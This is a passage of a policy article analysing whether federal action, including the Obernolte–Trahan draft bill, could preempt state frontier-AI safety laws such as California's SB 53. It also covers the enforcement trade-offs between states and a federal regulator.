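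The order did not cancel any state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a statute, a regulation authorised by statute, or the Constitution, so the task force needs a legal argument against each law it challenges. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be of little use against SB 53, which does not concern race or sex.

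The department could argue instead that a state law burdens interstate commerce, since a developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and another for Texas. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states.

Free speech may be a stronger ground. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 also forces it to publish its opinions, about catastrophic risk. California could answer that a description of a company's own safety tests is much more factual than a definition of hate speech. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow it would have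 almost no effect, because a developer could choose not to write one.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Congress could block state laws without relying on any of these arguments. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. The sponsors released it for comment before formally introducing it, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

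The draft takes the $500 million revenue threshold and the framework duty from the state laws, and defines catastrophic risk in much the same way. Its penalties are far higher, at up to $1 million a day. If a court treated skipping a promised test as one continuing breach, a developer that then kept the model on sale for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Even with a one in ten chance of being caught, the developer's expected penalty would be $9 million.

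Trahan's office describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, and says state attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce the standards. This is a considerable concession because, after *Slaughter*, any federal agency that shared the job would answer to the president, and the attorneys general would be the only public enforcers he could not dismiss.

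The draft could also create a standing problem that states don't have now. California enforces its own law under SB 53, but under the draft it would be enforcing a federal one. Congress has let states enforce federal statutes before, including one on children's online privacy, but usually on behalf of residents affected by the violation. A federal judge might ask how a skipped test had injured anyone in California. Congress could reduce the risk by expressly allowing these cases in state courts, where Article III does not apply.

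The word "specifically" may matter just as much, because consumer protection and public nuisance laws do not specifically regulate AI, so California's suit against OpenAI might survive. But the state wants an order that would change how OpenAI tests unreleased models, and the company would surely argue that this in effect regulates development. If Congress wants attorneys general to keep their older powers, it should say so in the text.

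### One enforcer or fifty?

The best argument for a national enforcer is that very few people can judge a frontier safety case. If several states compete for them, each may end up with only a few, while one federal office could build a proper team. Federal testers can also use classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, which a state office would struggle to get. A national rule would also cover every developer, including one that moved to a state without a safety law.

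The three state frontier laws share a template, and a developer can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. This weakens the usual complaint about fifty conflicting rules, though that could change if other states required different tests or banned different models.

The states' main advantage is that no single official can halt enforcement in all of them. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the nonprofits suing the five developers, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption. ARI's alternative is a federal minimum that states may exceed. Meeting the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, which would remove most of the duplicated paperwork. Developers would still have to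 meet any stricter state requirements, which the draft's supporters want to avoid.

Banking is a warning against leaving enforcement to Washington alone. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory lending. New York's attorney general nevertheless began investigating whether several of these banks discriminated against minority borrowers, and the regulator sued to stop him. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), after the mortgage market had collapsed, the Supreme Court held that the state could sue national banks under its own fair lending laws but could not use its own subpoenas to examine them before suing.

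A similar compromise would be much less useful for AI, because a skipped test, unlike an unfair loan, gives no customer a reason to complain. If Congress let states sue developers but reserved investigations for a federal agency, states would mostly have to wait for that agency to act.
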